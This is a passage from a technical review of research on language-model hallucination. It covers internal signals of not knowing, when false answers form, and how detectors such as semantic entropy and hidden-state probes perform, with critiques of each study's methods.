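### Is there anything inside that corresponds to not knowing?

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive account. They argue that hallucination is built into the transformer, the network behind nearly all current language models. In their view, a transformer learns which words tend to occur together, not facts about the world, so when it has little text to draw on, it produces something that fits the pattern. They argue that rewards can change how it phrases an answer but can't train it to recognise ignorance, because ignorance has "no internal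 correlate".

The evidence comes from a study of a system called a Licensing Oracle, which compares a model's answers with an outside database and blocks any that it can't confirm. In tests on US rivers and on philosophers, no false answer got through. The study reports that without this check the model kept giving false answers, even when prompting or fine-tuning had given it the option to decline.

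This shows that an outside check works well when a reliable database covers the question. We learn little from it about what is inside the model, because a perfect filter would block false answers even from a model that was very good at detecting when it didn't know. Finding some errors after fine-tuning also doesn't show that fine-tuning can't help.

The claim about internal correlates conflicts with most of the evidence from inside models. Ferrando's "unknown" feature separates subjects that a model knows from those it doesn't, and strengthening or removing it changes how often the model declines to answer. Lindsey changed similar features and turned refusals into invented answers, and invented answers into refusals. These results come from a few fairly small models, but one good counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what transformers can't do.

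Ackermann and Emanuilov might reply that these features record only statistical familiarity, and that a model has no beliefs to be uncertain about. Finding more features wouldn't settle that philosophical question. But they also make the practical prediction that a model can't determine when it should decline to answer. The refusals in Lu's tests are evidence against this, at least for invented subjects, and Kang's results show that rewards can make refusals depend on how familiar a question is.

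A transformer has to keep producing text, but that text can be "I don't know". This requirement therefore doesn't support their further claim that a transformer can't choose to withhold an answer. They are right that models learn to write "I don't know" from examples. In Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2, though, whether the model writes it depends partly on internal features that track what the model knows.

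The rebuttal is more convincing when limited to cases where a model has stored a strong but wrong association. The model may then lack any signal that it should decline, in which case better incentives would do little to make it do so. The signals that researchers understand best indicate whether a subject is familiar, not whether the model has a particular fact about it. In the Karpathy example, no signal that the fact was missing was strong enough to prevent an answer. Detectors also struggled to separate Cheang's associated errors from correct answers.

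Researchers could test this by choosing subjects that a model recognises and comparing questions about them that it can and can't answer. If features like Ferrando's uncertainty feature still separated the two groups, and suppressing those features made the model guess more, the model would have a usable signal that it lacks a fact, as well as one that it doesn't recognise a name. If not, the rebuttal would hold for errors about familiar subjects, though it fails for unfamiliar ones.

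## When does the model settle on the false answer?

Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland. When the prompt also included an instruction to be accurate and factual, it answered "Arctic fox". The model could produce the right answer, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the error. Something shifted it to the false answer between reading the prompt and writing the reply. Researchers have looked for the point where this happens in the sequence of words a model writes and in the layers that produce each word.

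### Errors despite knowledge

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, collected many cases like this from three open models: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They started with 30,000 questions from each of two sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and tested each model as follows:

1. Show the model three worked examples and ask the question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling at a temperature of 0.5.
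2. Count the answer as known if all six replies contain it, and as unknown if none does. Discard the rest, about 5% of questions.
3. Ask the known questions again with a different introduction. Count any reply without the right answer as an error despite knowledge.

HK+ means a hallucination despite knowledge, and HK− means one caused by ignorance. For each introduction, the table gives the lowest and highest error rates among the three models on questions whose answers they knew.

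| Introduction | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Request for factual answers | 4.0% to 5.3% | 8.2% to 11.9% |
| Request in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother | 4.1% to 5.9% | 9.0% to 12.6% |
| Story about a weak student who should guess, with typing errors | 4.2% to 6.4% | 9.0% to 13.9% |
| Three other questions with wrong answers | 10.6% to 18.3% | 15.7% to 23.5% |

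Even a request for accuracy led to errors. But the first three introductions came with one worked example instead of three, which may explain part of the change. The grading also required an exact match within the first five tokens, so a correct answer worded differently counted as false.

Most errors still came from a lack of knowledge. Based on the published counts for the character voices, errors despite knowledge made up 5% to 11% of each model's errors.

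Simhi and colleagues then added another instruction to be factual. This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer, but no more than 3.2% of those it made because it didn't know. The difference is partly built into the test, which counts an answer as known if the model gets it right with another prompt. Any change of wording might therefore restore some right answers, so it would be useful to compare the instruction with an irrelevant extra sentence.

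The three models knew many of the same facts but mostly made their errors on different ones. The researchers measured the overlap between two models with the same score that Cavus and colleagues used for sets of neurons, where 1 means identical sets. The overlap in the questions that the models knew was about 0.8 on TriviaQA and about 0.6 on Natural Questions. The overlap in their errors on questions that both models knew was only 0.1 to 0.36. If two models each got a random 5% of questions wrong, the expected overlap would be about 0.03, and at 20% it would be about 0.11. So the highest overlaps are well above chance, but most of these errors are specific to one model. This is compatible with the agreement that Kim, Garg and colleagues found, because they looked only at questions that both models got wrong.

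### Confident errors

A model that can answer a question correctly might still give a false answer because it is uncertain between the two. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* by measuring the models' confidence. They used the same three models, their chat versions and the larger Gemma-2-27B. They introduced the questions with either the story about the weak student or a child's request for help with a school project. This time they removed the 10% to 45% of apparent errors that were doubtful, such as synonyms of the right answer. For the models of up to 9 billion parameters, that left 375 to 3,091 errors for each combination of model, question set and introduction.

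The researchers measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy, which is the spread of meanings across repeated answers. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from an equal number of false ones. Between 10% and 40% of the false answers were above the confidence threshold. The researchers call these errors CHOKE, for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence". A detector that relies on confidence would miss them.

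An answer can count as "certain" here even at a low probability, as in one printed example to which Gemma assigned just 31%. Chat models were more confident than base models when wrong. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 50%, while about 20% of the chat version's had at least 90%.

Confident errors were also more likely to recur. For the chat version of Mistral on TriviaQA, the confident errors under the two introductions overlapped by 36%, compared with 14% for the least confident errors and 8% for equally large sets of errors chosen at random. The same order held for all six models on both question sets. A confident error is therefore easier to predict from another version of the prompt than other errors are, at least in these models.

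Some of these confident errors may be correct answers. In one of the six printed examples, a model gave "species richness" as the measure of how many different species live in an area, while the answer key had "biodiversity". In another, a model was asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space* and named Molly Parker, from the 2018 remake, while the key had June Lockhart, from the original series. Both models' answers look right. We should expect faulty keys among confident errors, as Bradley found among questions that nearly every model got "wrong".

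Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, combine knowledge and confidence into four categories of false answer.

| | Confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model lacks the right answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

They also checked the knowledge test by steering models, or changing their hidden states to make their answers more factual. Steering can't supply a fact that the model never stored, so it should reduce only errors despite knowledge. It reduced those by up to 22% and errors from ignorance by less than 8%. This supports the distinction, although the drop in errors from ignorance suggests that the test misses some stored facts.

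### At which word does the answer go wrong?

Six right answers under one prompt don't show how close the model was to the right answer when it gave the false one. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) looked at models' probabilities when they gave false answers. They studied 18 Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, half of them chat models and half base models.

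Yeom and colleagues first looked at entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is 1 if two tokens each have a 50% chance and about 0.08 if one has 99% and the other 1%. Within a sentence, it is near zero at most tokens because grammar and the earlier words largely determine what comes next. It rises sharply at the few points where several continuations are plausible, such as where a person is named. They call the token where the answer begins the *commitment step*.

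Across 500 full-sentence answers by Qwen3.5-9B, average entropy was highest at the commitment step. But entropy peaked at that step in only 20% of individual answers, and within one token of it in 32%. A jump in entropy therefore does not reliably show where a particular answer begins.

The main experiment avoids this problem by asking for short answers. Chat models then usually begin with the answer itself, so the commitment step is the first token. Yeom and colleagues put 3,000 questions to each model and calculated

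right-answer probability = sum of the probabilities of all tokens that begin an accepted form of the right answer

In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave a probability of 24% to "Saint", 13% to "C" and 12% to "St", about half in total. But the most probable single token was "Mos", at 31%, so greedy decoding chose it.

A false answer counts as a *commitment failure* if the model assigned the right answer a probability of at least 20%. The table shows results for six of the nine chat models, as percentages of all wrong answers.

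| Chat model | Wrong answers out of 3,000 | Commitment failures | Failures that began with a wrong token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 (2.9%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 (6.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 (6.0%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 (3.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 (8.8%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 (10.2%) |

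The larger models made fewer errors but more commitment failures, which also made up a larger share of their errors. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models more often fail to use their stored knowledge.

The figures for all commitment failures overstate this, because they measure the probability of a first token rather than a whole answer. In roughly 80% of the failures, the model began with a token from the right answer but continued with a different answer, such as "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The high probability of "Adam" may have come entirely from "Adam Levine". The researchers acknowledge this problem. The last column gives a stricter count, from 3% to 10% of errors, though even in that column a token such as "C" could begin many other answers.

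The divergent answers also suggest that the first token does not always determine whether an answer will be false. In the chat models with at least 70 billion parameters, 77% to 83% of these answers did not visibly differ from the right one until the third token or later.

Training as an assistant seems to make models assign a higher probability to the wrong tokens they choose. Among answers that began with a wrong token, the average probability of that token rose from 31% in the smallest Qwen chat model to 57% in the largest, and from 33% to 49% in Llama. In base models it stayed at roughly 30% regardless of size. This fits Ansari's finding that, when picking random numbers, assistant models concentrate their probability on fewer numbers than base models do.

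Yeom and colleagues also argue that failures differ from right answers in how the model divides the right answer's probability among its spellings. In Qwen3.5-9B, they compared 128 failures that began with a wrong token with 840 right answers. The right answer had a total probability of at least 20% in every case. Its most probable spelling averaged 26% in the failures and 78% in the right answers. Much of this gap follows from how they chose the two groups. The model picks a wrong token only if that token is more probable than every right spelling, so no right spelling in the failures could exceed 50%.

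They suggest choosing answers by adding up the probabilities of all their spellings, which would have given the right answer in the Saint Basil's Cathedral example. Based on their figures, this should mainly help small models and base models. In the largest chat models, one spelling already had nearly all of the right answer's probability, and the wrong token was still more probable.

### Two answers from one prompt

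When a model is nearly evenly split between a right and a false answer, sampling can produce either one. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) ran 61 prompts 20 times each on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, at a temperature of 0.7. Twenty-seven of the prompts each produced at least two right and two false answers. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with the right answer, Naypyidaw, 3 times and with false answers, such as the former capital Yangon, 17 times.

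Whether the model gave both kinds of answer depended heavily on the type of prompt. It gave both to 13 of the 14 prompts with a false premise, such as one that places the Amazon in Europe, but to only 8 of the 22 prompts about invented things. It hallucinated every time on another 9 of those 22.

Akarlar then compared the model's token probabilities in the right and false runs. They were identical before the first token, because the prompt was the same, but clearly differed by the next step in 23 of the 25 prompts analysed. Akarlar takes this split as evidence that the model commits to an answer at once. But once one run has written "Naypyidaw" and another "Yangon", the model is continuing different texts, so we would expect its predictions to differ immediately.

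The central experiment uses *activation patching*, which copies a hidden state from one run into another. Akarlar copied states from false runs into correct ones to see whether the answer would become false, and from correct runs into false ones to see whether it would become correct. Akarlar ran 24 trials in each direction for each of the model's 28 layers, using 8 prompts.

Patching corrupted 87.5% of correct runs and repaired 33.3% of false ones, each measured at the layer where it was most effective. Without patching, new runs of the same prompts were correct 10.4% of the time. Akarlar concludes that a model easily settles on a false answer and is then hard to correct.

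That conclusion also depends on how often new runs of these prompts are false. If only 10.4% are right, most of the rest are probably false, so a right run that simply started afresh would usually end up false too. Akarlar's figures for each layer fit this explanation. These are the outcomes averaged over all 28 layers:

| Patch | Ended right | Ended false | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| State from a right run into a false run | 15.9% | 67.3% | 16.8% |
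| State from a false run into a right run | 15.6% | 68.0% | 16.4% |

Once Akarlar had patched a run, the outcomes were almost the same whether it had started out right or false. The two patching directions appear asymmetric because the experiment counts false endings in one and right endings in the other, on prompts that usually produce false answers.

The best repair rate could also be luck. Even if the true rate were 16% in every layer, there would be about a 55% chance that at least one of the 28 layers would reach 33.3%. Akarlar calls the results for the best layers exploratory and recommends at least 100 trials per condition.

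Akarlar also reports that repair works better when it continues over several tokens. At layer 20, the repair rate rose from 12.5% with one patched token to 33.3% with four. But the paper gives four different rates for patching a single token at that layer, ranging from 12.5% to 33.3%, so the improvement is no larger than the variation between repeats of the same test.

Another result suggests that the prompt largely determines the risk of hallucination before the model writes anything. A probe using hidden states at the end of each prompt predicted the prompt's hallucination rate with a correlation of 0.78. But the probe seems to have learned mainly to recognise the type of prompt, since the correlation was close to zero among prompts about invented things and slightly negative among those with false premises.

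### At which layer?

A false answer may also form across the model's layers, before the model writes a token. Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) tried to follow this process in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*. In one example, the prompt describes someone seeing a bass at a concert, and the model Olmo 2 wrongly identifies the bass as a fish.

They combine several existing methods, including patching and Sun and colleagues' search for the parts of a prompt that trigger an error. For each layer, they use the results to draw a network of concepts joined by links of different strengths. They then calculate the coherence of the model's reasoning:

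coherence = total strength of the links that support the right reading / total strength of all active links

If the links from "concert" to the musical instrument have a total strength of 3 and those from "bass" to fish have a strength of 1, the coherence is 0.75.

Bhatia and colleagues describe three stages in a hallucination. At the *onset layer*, a false reading begins to compete with the right one. At the *inversion point*, the false reading becomes stronger. At the *commitment layer*, the right reading has collapsed and the false one is stable. In an example from Qwen 3, the false reading, money, began to compete with the right one, river, at layer 15, and the model had settled on money by layer 28.

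Models with lower average coherence hallucinated more. The correlation was −0.863, which accounts for about three-quarters of the variation, but the measure is partly circular. Coherence compares the links for the right and wrong readings in the final layer. These links directly affect the model's output, so a low score means nearly the same thing as a wrong answer. Calculating coherence also requires knowing which reading is right.

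The three stages also don't show that the commitment layer is a point of no return, as the researchers call it. To show that it is, they would need to restore the right reading at different layers and find that this changes the answer before the commitment layer but not after it. Without such interference, the same prompt always produces the same probabilities, so in one sense the outcome is fixed before the first layer. The layer at which a false reading appears may simply be the first at which the researchers' tools can detect it.

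This account also differs from Ruscio and Thompson's, in which a signal of uncertainty is present inside the model but has too little influence on the output.

### Basins of attraction

Akarlar explains false answers using the idea of a *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which a system that changes over time ends up in the same state. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl settles at the bottom, and rolls back there after a small push. If false answers worked like this, a model that had drifted towards one would tend to return to it after a small disturbance.

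Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, define such a basin mathematically. They take 1,000 prompts that contain almost no information, such as "The" or "Hello", and average their hidden states at each layer. The average at layer ℓ is the reference state μ(ℓ), the centre of the basin. The basin contains every hidden state *h* within a distance *r* of that centre:

‖*h* − μ(ℓ)‖ ≤ *r*

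This region counts as a hallucination basin only if hidden states that enter it stay in the corresponding region at later layers, and all states inside it lead to the same output probabilities whatever the prompt.

States will stay inside if each layer moves them closer to the centre. If *f* is the change that a layer makes to a hidden state, the condition is

‖*f*(*h*) − μ(ℓ+1)‖ ≤ α ‖*h* − μ(ℓ)‖, with α less than 1

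After *k* such layers, the distance from the centre is at most α^*k* × *r*. With α = 0.8, for example, ten layers reduce the maximum distance to about 11% of *r*, so details from the prompt can have little effect on the answer.

The proof shows that layers with this property would trap a hidden state, but not that real models have such layers. The definition also doesn't require the model's answer to be false. A model whose hidden state contained little information about the prompt might instead reply "I don't know".

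The definition fits some hallucinations better than others. A state that resembles the model's response to "Hello" could explain why a model invents a father for an obscure person, since the name has little influence on the answer. In Cheang's study, the hidden states behind such errors resembled each other more than those behind correct answers. The definition fits the answer "Yangon" less well, because that answer depends on the question being about Myanmar. For common misconceptions, Cherukuri and Varshney propose several competing basins. They also report that true and false answers separate more clearly on short factual questions than on summaries and misconceptions, where the two often overlap.

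Pushing the hidden states of true answers towards a basin made hallucination more likely. This shows that the direction matters, but it is weak evidence that the basin attracts hidden states. Moving a hidden state towards the average for uninformative prompts removes information about the question, which should cause errors even without any attraction.

### Attraction or the effect of earlier words?

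A model might also persist with a false answer for a simpler reason, which is that it predicts each token from all the text so far, including its own mistakes. In 2023, Muru Zhang and colleagues called this effect *snowballing*. According to Simhi and colleagues' summary of the finding, a model that has stated something false is more likely to then give a false explanation for it.

The experiment with wrong worked examples gives similar evidence. When the prompt already contained three false answers, such as Berlin as the capital of France, the models got more known questions wrong than after any other introduction. The models hadn't written those falsehoods, so false text can cause further errors even when the model hasn't already committed to an answer. This isn't quite the same effect, though, because the models may have been imitating a pattern of wrong answers rather than staying consistent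 with a particular one.

Akarlar's example of Yangon also fits the simpler account. In one false run, the model gave the wrong city, Yangon, and then correctly described it as the largest city in Myanmar.

The same account could explain why one of Akarlar's preliminary experiments failed. He identified a direction in the hidden states that was linked to hallucination and removed it while the model generated text, but the signal returned within two or three tokens. Akarlar takes this as a sign of a basin, though the model could have rebuilt the signal from any false words already in the text, which would still be part of its input.

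The two explanations are hard to tell apart in an ordinary run because a transformer's hidden states depend only on its weights and the text. If a researcher types "Yangon" after the prompt, the hidden states are the same as if the model had generated the word itself. Akarlar's definition of a basin across tokens includes the effect of feeding each new word back into the model, so it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation.

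A fairer version of the patching experiment would use prompts that produce right and false answers equally often. It would also insert unrelated states into right runs, to check whether an arbitrary disturbance is enough to make them false. If false runs were still harder to change than right ones, that would be evidence for a deeper basin. Researchers could also disturb a false run in many ways and check whether the resulting hidden states converge.

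The most direct test would be to replace "Yangon" with "Naypyidaw" in the text but keep some of the hidden states from the false run. If the model went on to describe Naypyidaw, the words alone would explain its behaviour. Something in the hidden states would be causing the error if the model returned to Yangon instead.

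## How do detectors use these regularities?

Developers can use a regularity to catch false answers without knowing its cause. For example, if a model's false answers vary more from sample to sample than its true ones, variation is a warning sign. Researchers have built detectors on most of the patterns they have found, including disagreement between repeated answers and package names that models keep inventing.

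### Disagreement between samples

The best-known detector uses *semantic entropy*, the spread of meanings across several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for confabulations in their narrow sense, wrong answers that change from one sample to the next. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with random sampling.
2. Use a language model to judge whether one answer implies another and the other way round. If both hold, put the two answers in the same cluster.
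3. Estimate the probability *p* of each cluster. The simplest version uses the cluster's share of the ten answers, so it needs only their text.
4. Add up the results over all clusters:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

If the ten answers form clusters of 5, 3 and 2, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten answers had different meanings, and 0 if they all had the same meaning.

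Ordinary entropy counts "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as three different answers, which makes the model look uncertain. Clustering answers by meaning avoids this, but it can be too strict. When Llama 2 dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the method put the two dates in separate clusters and wrongly flagged a hallucination.

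Farquhar and colleagues tested six open chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. These scores cover all wrong answers, including consistent errors that the method can't detect, so they probably understate how well it detects confabulations.

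A probe trained on the models' hidden states also scored only 0.69. The probe could have found consistent errors as well as confabulations, yet it still did worse, so Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations make up a large part of the models' errors. That inference depends on how good the probe was, and later probes have done much better.

Long answers need extra steps because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people and split the text into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the semantic entropy over the questions. This method worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

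Ten identical false answers have an entropy of 0, just like ten identical true ones. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work, Farquhar acknowledged that the method won't catch consistent mistakes. It can also miss less consistent ones. If a model gives the same false answer 90% of the time, all ten samples have a 35% chance of containing it.

### Invented names in long answers

Probes avoid the extra computation of repeated sampling because they read hidden states that the model computes anyway. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model writes. They chose these items, which they call entities, because each one occupies specific tokens, whereas a false claim may be spread over a whole sentence.

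To get training data, they had five open models write long, detailed answers to thousands of questions. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities, searched the web for evidence and labelled each one. The probe gives every token *i* a score between 0 and 1:

*p*ᵢ = σ(**w** · **h**ᵢ + *b*)

Here **h**ᵢ is the token's hidden state near the end of the network, the weights **w** and the constant *b* are learned in training, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. Only part of an entity may be wrong, such as the final digits in "born in 2002", so training starts by applying the entity's label to all its tokens and gradually shifts to applying it only to the highest-scoring one.

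A second version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. The table shows the AUROC of each method for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

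The results on medicine and mathematics are the most impressive, because the probes had no training examples from either test. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe scored lower on TriviaQA than the entropy of the next token (0.92 against 0.94), so a probe isn't always worth using for short answers.

The adapters can change what the model writes. When Obeso and colleagues added a penalty for these changes, the smaller model's outputs stayed almost the same and the AUROC was still 0.89.

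These scores are too low for unsupervised use. The best probe for long factual answers catches 72% of unsupported entities at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. In a report with 1,000 names and dates, 200 of them invented, the probe would flag 144 of the invented ones and miss 56. It would also flag 80 real ones, so more than a third of its warnings would be false.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop Llama-3.3-70B mid-answer and make it decline. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and got fewer than 30% of its attempts right. Stopping the model more readily raised the share of attempts it got right, but they estimate that reducing hallucinations meaningfully would also eliminate about half of the correct answers.

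The labels are another weak point. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with Claude on 84%. When the researchers planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, Claude caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. An entity also counted as hallucinated if Claude found too little information to decide. A real but obscure person could therefore be labeled "hallucinated" in both the training and the test data, and a probe that detected only obscurity would be scored as correct for flagging that person.

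### Transfer between models

The probes also worked on text that other models wrote. In this test, the probe's own model read the finished text, and the probe used the resulting hidden states. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text.

This result changes how we should interpret the probes, because a probe attached to Mistral can't detect any uncertainty inside Llama when Llama wrote a name. It has to rely on the text and on what Mistral has stored, for example whether Mistral recognises the name in that context. Such recognition resembles the familiarity signal that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma.

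The effects of model size fit this explanation. Probes on larger models did better, and every probe did worse on text written by larger models. A small model may not have learned a fact that a larger one has, so its probe can't easily distinguish that fact from an invention. However, the larger models also had larger adapters, which may explain some of their advantage.

### A shift in the average

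A linear probe is about the simplest classifier there is, and some researchers have tried more elaborate ones. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, argue that these are unnecessary. They gave three open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, right and wrong answers from three existing datasets. They then averaged the hidden states for each group and took the difference:

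**δ** = average for false answers − average for true answers

To use this as a detector, we measure how far a new hidden state lies along **δ**. This measurement alone had an average AUROC of 0.834. A linear probe on the whole hidden state, with a penalty on large weights, reached 0.952. So the shift in the average gives a good detector, but it ranks a true answer above a false one about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for the full probe. That is a large difference for a signal that Lee and colleagues describe as overwhelmingly dominated by the shift.

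The rest of the hidden state can help a detector correct for differences unrelated to truth, such as topic. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 higher on average for false answers, but also rises and falls with the topic. A second number follows the topic in the same way but has the same average for true and false answers, so it is useless by itself. Subtracting it from the first removes the effect of the topic and makes the shift much easier to detect. Linear discriminant analysis, which makes this kind of correction, scored 0.920, closing about 73% of the gap between using the shift alone and using the full probe.

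Lee and colleagues also removed the **δ** direction from the hidden states and found that a linear probe then scored 0.499, no better than guessing. A linear probe trained on two groups with the same average will score at chance whatever else differs between them, because the best weights that training can find are zero. The result therefore doesn't prove that the shift is necessary, as they claim. If false answers were more widely scattered around the shared average, for instance, a curved boundary could still separate them from true ones.

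None of twelve more complicated alternatives clearly beat the linear probe, which is the better evidence for simple probes. Combining layers hardly helped either. Lee and colleagues averaged the predictions of probes at the five most useful layers and reached 0.954, compared with 0.952 for the best single layer and 0.941 for the middle layer. With averaging, though, nobody has to know the best layer in advance.

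The signal was also spread over many neurons. The 200 selected neurons, about 5% of the total, gave 98% of the full probe's AUROC, but 100 neurons chosen at random still gave an AUROC of 0.84. When the researchers repeated the selection on different parts of the data, the sets of top 20 neurons had only four in common. This agrees with what Cavus and colleagues found about H-Neurons, the small sets of neurons that Gao and colleagues used as a detector.

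All these figures come from tests in which the models read answers supplied by the datasets rather than generating their own. They may be a better guide to how well detectors recognise falsehoods that a model reads than falsehoods that it generates.

### Probes for closed models

Companies that sell access to their models usually keep the hidden states private. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) therefore uses the hidden states of a second, open model that reads the response. The method applies to systems that retrieve passages from a document collection and have a model answer from them. The second model, called the observer, reads the passages, the question and the response once, without generating text. A program averages the observer's hidden states at a middle layer over the words of the response, compresses the average to 512 numbers and passes them to a linear classifier.

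The compression stops the classifier from memorising its 15,090 training examples. Without it, the classifier for the largest observer had an almost perfect AUROC on the training data but 0.80 on new responses, which compression raised to 0.894. Penalising large weights more heavily worked equally well.

Rathmayr and colleagues tested observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 2,700 responses by six models from 2023, including GPT-4. The AUROC ranged from 0.879 for the smallest observer to 0.894 for the largest. Each check took 60 to 198 milliseconds on a data-centre chip. Semantic entropy takes seconds because it needs five to ten times as much computation as generating one answer.

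The combined score is inflated because the six models hallucinated at very different rates, from 9% of responses for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral-7B. A detector could do better than chance by recognising GPT-4's style and giving its responses low scores. When Rathmayr and colleagues scored each model's responses separately, the largest observer averaged 0.857 and scored 0.811 on GPT-4. Leaving a model out of the training data lowered scores by at most about 0.02.

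They also asked the observers directly whether any part of a response lacked support. The replies had AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.73, far below those of the probes on the same models. Ferrando and colleagues similarly found that Gemma's statements about its own knowledge didn't match its internal signal. But the comparison favours the probes, which were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the observers got a single untuned prompt.

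Rathmayr and colleagues say they know of no earlier work that probes a model other than the one that wrote the response. Obeso and colleagues did this in 2025, but they checked general facts rather than support from supplied passages. The difference matters to users because a grounding probe tests whether the passages support a statement. A false statement repeated from a passage should therefore pass, while a true statement from the model's memory should fail.

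### Features for kinds of error

Most probes warn of a possible error without identifying its type. In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried to build a detector from recognisable features instead. They used existing sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B, each with 131,072 features.

Chen and colleagues first looked for the layers where false answers move away from true ones, measuring the squared distance between an answer's features and the average features of true answers. The gap between the two groups stayed near zero until layer 22 and grew about twentyfold between layers 23 and 35. They compare this to a phase transition, such as water freezing. Part of the growth could come from features simply being more active in later layers. If every feature became twice as active, squared distances would quadruple even if true and false answers were no easier to tell apart.

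Within those layers, they gave each feature *i* a score for how much it favours the wrong word over the right one:

*C*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ × **d**ᵢ · (**u**_wrong − **u**_right)

The feature's activity is *s*ᵢ, and **d**ᵢ is the direction the feature adds to the hidden state. The model scores a possible next word by comparing the hidden state with that word's list of numbers, **u**. Suppose a feature has an activity of 2, and each unit of activity adds 0.5 to the score of a wrong year and subtracts 0.3 from the score of the right one. Each unit then moves the difference between the two scores by 0.8 in favor of the wrong year, so the feature's *C* is 2 × 0.8, or 1.6.

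They kept the 100 features with the highest average scores and trained a linear classifier on them. It had an AUROC of 0.93 on 360 new examples from HaluEval, a collection of true and hallucinated answers, and 0.80 on TriviaQA, which it had not trained on. An earlier method that uses whole hidden states scored 0.84 and 0.79, so the classifier was barely better on TriviaQA. A classifier that used 100 random features from the same layers scored 0.76 on HaluEval.

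Only four features come with a described type of error:

- One was most active when the answer contained the wrong year 1993.
- One went with shifted numbers, such as a date four years too late.
- One went with confusions within a field, such as Edison for Tesla.
- One went with swaps between famous people, such as Rowling for Tolkien.

Chen and colleagues found these features by searching the 50 highest-ranked for those whose strongest examples were all hallucinations. We would therefore expect nearly all of the 40 strongest examples to be hallucinations, and 39 were. The types also reflect the data, since the researchers had made half of the HaluEval errors numerical and half about names. The other 96 features may detect errors just as well without having any clear meaning.

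Although Chen and colleagues call their method causal, they didn't switch the features off to see whether the answers improved. The features are still useful for detection, but only a test like that could show that a feature causes the model to give the wrong year.

### Removing a word from the prompt

The overshadowing law predicts how often a common association will displace a rarer one. With a related method, Zhang and colleagues try to predict whether this will happen on a particular prompt, before the model writes anything. They use the same comparison as in CoDA, removing one word of the prompt at a time and checking how much the leading answers change. If removing "African" from a request for an African researcher barely changes them, the model is probably ignoring the word.

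Their 2025 version adds up the negative CoDA scores of the plausible next tokens. A token's score is negative when the token is more probable without the word. The method then adds a term for tokens that are plausible only with the word, because these suggest that the word still has some influence.

In the earlier example, "Bengio" had a probability of 30% with the word "African" and 40% without it, so it contributes ln(0.30/0.40), or −0.29. The African researcher's name was more probable with the word, so it adds nothing, leaving the total at −0.29. The published rule treats a negative total as evidence that nothing is wrong, even though "Bengio" is still the leading answer here. The rule's sign seems to be reversed, and anyone using the method should check it first.

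The results are hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues reported F1 scores between 42% and 84% for the 2024 version, depending on the model and the task. F1 combines precision (the share of warnings that are right) and recall (the share of errors that trigger a warning):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On questions about celebrities, Llama-2-13B hallucinated 86% of the time, and the forecast had an F1 of 67.5%. A detector that flagged every question would have 86% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of about 93%. The forecast beat this rule in some other cases. On artificial data, for example, Phi-2 hallucinated about 43% of the time, so flagging every question would score about 60%, while the forecast scored 64% to 84%.

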